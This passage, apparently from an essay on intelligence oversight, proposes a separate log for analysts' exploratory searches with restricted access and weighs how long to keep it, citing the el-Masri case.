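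An agency could log exploratory work separately. Managers could not read this log or use it to assess performance, and only an inspector with a written reason could open it. If an idea later supported a report, the system would copy the relevant entries into the permanent record. Reiter could then ask about the allied government freely, but if an analyst looked up a former husband, the log would still record the search.

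The hardest choice is how long to keep the exploratory log. Deleting it after 90 days would reassure analysts, but serious errors can take years to be discovered. The CIA's inspector general reported on Khaled el-Masri's detention three years after his release. A compromise is to delete ordinary exploratory entries on schedule, but suspend deletion as soon as someone files a complaint or an agency recalls a related report. Entries about a mistake will still be lost if nobody notices it before the scheduled deletion.
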